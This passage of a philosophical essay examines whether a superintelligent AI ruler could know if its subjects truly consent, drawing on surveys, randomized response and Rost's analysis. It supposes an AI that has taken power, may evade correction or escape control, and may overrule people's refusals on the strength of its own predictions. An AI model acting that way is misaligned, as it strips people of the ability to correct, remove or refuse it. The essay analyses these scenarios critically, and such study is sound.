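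A promise not to punish critics still leaves people hoping for favors. Two applicants for the same job may both praise the ruler because each thinks praise will help. A human official can avoid this by judging applications without names on them. A ruler that monitors everyone cannot easily prove that it has ignored something it knows. It has even less control over whether neighbors shun a critic.

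### Opinions recorded before the ruler existed

People surveyed before a superintelligence takes power have no such ruler to fear, and recent surveys show considerable unease about building one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping it under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

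Fewer surveys have asked whether AI should make decisions for people. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of American citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. *How the World Lives with AI*, by the research organization Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that 37% of people surveyed across 70 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Only a minority held this view, though an earlier CIP post, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, describes it as the consistent view of the global public.

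People's support for using AI in political decisions depends on how much power it would have. *A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians* (Landi, 2019) reports a 2019 survey in which a quarter of the Europeans questioned wanted AI to make important political decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a later study in which more than 60% approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment in which people regarded fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human officials. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where people accepted AI as a tool for members of parliament but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

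Many people are also unsure that humans would stay in charge of AI that governments already use. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), a survey of OECD member countries, 37% of respondents were confident that government agencies would keep human oversight and the final say in critical areas, and 36% were not. 35% were not confident of any of six good outcomes, including lower costs and fair treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,594 people, 49% wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted more.

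If a superintelligence took power tomorrow and claimed a mandate, these surveys would be evidence against it. They would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence that had governed well for 20 years, because none of them asked about that. After 80 years, almost everyone who had answered such surveys would be dead. Current opinion is also unsettled in some countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about the merits of AI.

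Some people may already be speaking with a future ruler in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. Anyone who expects this has reason to think such a system might one day read what they write now. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* imagines a superintelligent head of government that tortures people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The essay calls this unlikely, but ends by suggesting that future overlords may be good to people who work on AI.

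The essay is partly playful, and the surveys do not show that ordinary people choose their answers this way. Most of the answers were unfavorable to powerful AI, so such flattery cannot yet be common. If it exists, true opposition is higher than the polls suggest. But the pressure to flatter would grow as a superintelligence came closer. People would know the most about the ruler just before it took power, when they would also have the most reason to be careful about what they said.

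### Secrecy and exit that the ruler cannot undo

In the coin-flip survey described earlier, "support" is always the safe answer. A better version of randomized response protects both answers. Each person draws a ball from a bag of ten, and nobody else sees it. Four balls tell the person to say "oppose," four to say "support," and two to tell the truth. An opponent therefore says "oppose" 60% of the time and a supporter 40% of the time. If *d* is the share of people who oppose the ruler, the share who say "oppose" is

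0.4 + 0.2*d*.

When 48% of people say "oppose," *d* is 40%. The ruler learns little about any one person. If it knows nothing else about a man, his saying "oppose" raises the probability that he is an opponent only from 40% to 50%.

This protection makes the survey less precise. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which would make it nearly useless to an ordinary pollster. With a million people, the margin is half a point. A superintelligence that could survey everyone could therefore give them much stronger protection than human pollsters can and still get a useful estimate.

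But the method works only if the ruler cannot see the ball, or work out which one the man drew by watching his hand move in the bag. Repetition would also expose him. If he answered the same question 100 times with a fresh draw each time, he would say "oppose" about 60 times if he was an opponent and about 40 times if he was a supporter. The ruler could then tell which one he was with more than 97% accuracy.

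Hiding the ball would not protect people from a ruler that was willing to punish the innocent. Such a ruler could punish everyone who said "oppose," including supporters who were following instructions. It could also punish a whole district where estimated opposition was high, because the method conceals individual views but not group estimates. People who feared this would have a reason to say "support" whatever ball they drew. Randomized response therefore requires limits on what the ruler can see and on what it can do with the results, and people have to believe in both limits.

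The ruler's assurance that it wasn't looking at people's answers would be another promise that nobody could enforce, so someone else would have to run the survey and be able to keep the ruler out. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems might check one another. One could guard the ballots, but people would need some way to know that the systems weren't working together.

The ability to leave could provide better evidence than any survey. If 97% of people stayed under the superintelligence when they could easily move to an equally pleasant country that it did not control, that would show most of them preferred its government or at least did not mind it much. Emigrants could also say freely what they thought once they were in the other country, though people who leave are not typical of those who stay. Simmons's objection would still apply to people who could not take their families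 and friends with them. The other country would also have to be safe from the superintelligence, since few people would settle in a place it could take over at any time.

Rost argues that a formal right to override a superintelligence is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. He lists three ways such a system might remain open to correction. It might be aligned with the value of accepting limits, its design might make evasion impossible, or it might lack the ability to escape. The first depends on the system's goodwill, and nobody has demonstrated the second in a system that capable. The third contradicts the assumption that the system is so capable. Rost also allows that a superintelligence might reason its way to accepting correction, perhaps to maintain people's trust, but this might be the first possibility in another form.

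A superintelligence that chose to respect a secret ballot or a border could also stop at any time, and people who knew this would still have a reason to be cautious. If it could not find out how people voted or pursue them across the border, its power would no longer be overwhelming. Secrecy and exit would then improve the evidence of consent by removing the overwhelming power that had distorted it.

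Rost uses the Roman dictator as a comparison. In an emergency, the Senate could give a dictator full authority for no more than six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis within 16 days and resigned immediately. He may have been unusually virtuous, but he also lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not.

### Which way the evidence leans

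Fear makes people overstate their support for a ruler, and the hope of concessions can make them understate it. With *q* again the concealment rate and *e* the probability that a supporter expresses disapproval, a person's disapproval multiplies the odds that they are an opponent by

(1 − *q*) / *e*,

and their approval multiplies the odds that they are a supporter by

(1 − *e*) / *q*.

If 95% of opponents hide their views and only one supporter in a thousand expresses disapproval, then disapproval multiplies the odds of opposition by 50, while approval multiplies the odds of support by only 1.05. Open dissent can therefore remain good evidence of opposition even when approval is almost worthless as evidence of support.

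Dissent loses this advantage if supporters can gain by voicing it. If *e* rises to 5% in the example, both multipliers equal 1, so neither approval nor disapproval is evidence of what a person thinks. A kind ruler could cause this by fixing whatever people complained about.

The two distortions probably affect different questions. Complaining about a hospital may lead to a better hospital and is unlikely to anger anyone, while telling the superintelligence that it should not rule is more dangerous and may achieve nothing. People could therefore exaggerate their complaints about services and hide their opposition to the ruler. If the superintelligence averaged all the criticism it received, it might think the two errors canceled out, even though its estimates would be wrong on both subjects.

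The evidence of consent therefore probably overstates support for the ruler. This is an inference from Kuran's model and from low-stakes experiments, since nobody has studied people under a ruler this powerful. It could be wrong if the ruler were harmless and people admired its critics, because some supporters might then pretend to oppose it.

### Whether it could simply work out what people think

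A defender of the superintelligence could object that comparing it to a dictator is unfair, because it would not depend on officials who might lie to it. It could also combine thousands of weak signs, such as what people buy, whom they avoid and how long they hesitate before praising it, and nobody could learn to control them all. Signs that respond differently to fear and to dislike could help it get around the identification problem.

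Current AI systems can already infer more about a group's preferences from limited data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used language models to predict the preferences of a whole group from a sample of its members. When the sample was smaller than about 30% of the group, the predictions were more accurate than estimates from the sample alone. Revel and Pénigaud cite an extreme version of this from Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

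The defender is probably right that a superintelligence would know its subjects' attitudes much better than any dictator has. Even a rough estimate might be enough, since it would distinguish 90% support from 40%. But to learn what a hesitation means, it would need examples of people whose real views it knew. Frightened people would not supply these, so it would have to learn from people in freer conditions and assume that the same signs meant the same thing under its rule.

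A superintelligence might also look for preferences that do not exist. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, compares a superintelligence that serves people to humans who serve ants. In one of his imagined memoirs, humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The narrator builds spaceships because the council has decided some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want here, because ants that understood the choice would be different creatures.

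A superintelligence would have this difficulty if it asked whether people consented to policies they could not understand. The difficulty is smaller when it asks whether it should rule at all, since people can understand what it means to have a ruler they cannot remove. But they may be unable to foresee what it would do with that power.

### Accurate inference and authority

Suppose the superintelligence works out what everyone thinks and announces that 90% of its subjects sincerely support it. They would have no independent way to check this. Rost argues that a superintelligence might be the only party able to tell whether a measure of its performance captured what people valued. People would need a good measure to evaluate the ruler, but judging whether a measure was good would take the same abilities that made the ruler hard to evaluate.

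Rost adds that checks on a ruler can fail together. The public needs to understand the ruler's reasons, assess its performance and contest its decisions, and each of these requires someone who can evaluate the ruler independently. In an invented example, three inspectors each have a 20% chance of missing a false claim about public support. If they investigate separately, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time, but they could all miss it 20% of the time if they have to rely on the ruler's data.

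Rost considers the objection that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to condemn rule by a superintelligence. He replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, are largely accountable by its standards although nobody elects them. This answers the charge that the framework rules out all unelected authority. But a critic who thinks good results are enough to justify a government need not accept his requirements.

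Revel and Pénigaud's objection applies even if the inference is accurate. They think that AI can help people discover what they have in common, but that its summaries of public opinion should not replace voting. Some of their reasons concern current language models, which are hard to interpret and can invent justifications for their outputs. A superintelligence might overcome these faults. They also argue that political authority depends on conditional authorization, which people give as relative equals and can withdraw. If a supposedly superintelligent system influenced political decisions, they say, this authorization "would become unconditional," because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment.

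A person could still say no to a superintelligent ruler, and the ruler could even record the refusal accurately. But if it is sure that it understands her better than she understands herself, it may treat her refusal as one more piece of data to weigh against her brain scans, spending and messages. If its model still predicts that she consents, the ruler can either accept her refusal, which means its prediction had no authority of its own, or overrule her, in which case it can no longer claim to govern her by her consent.
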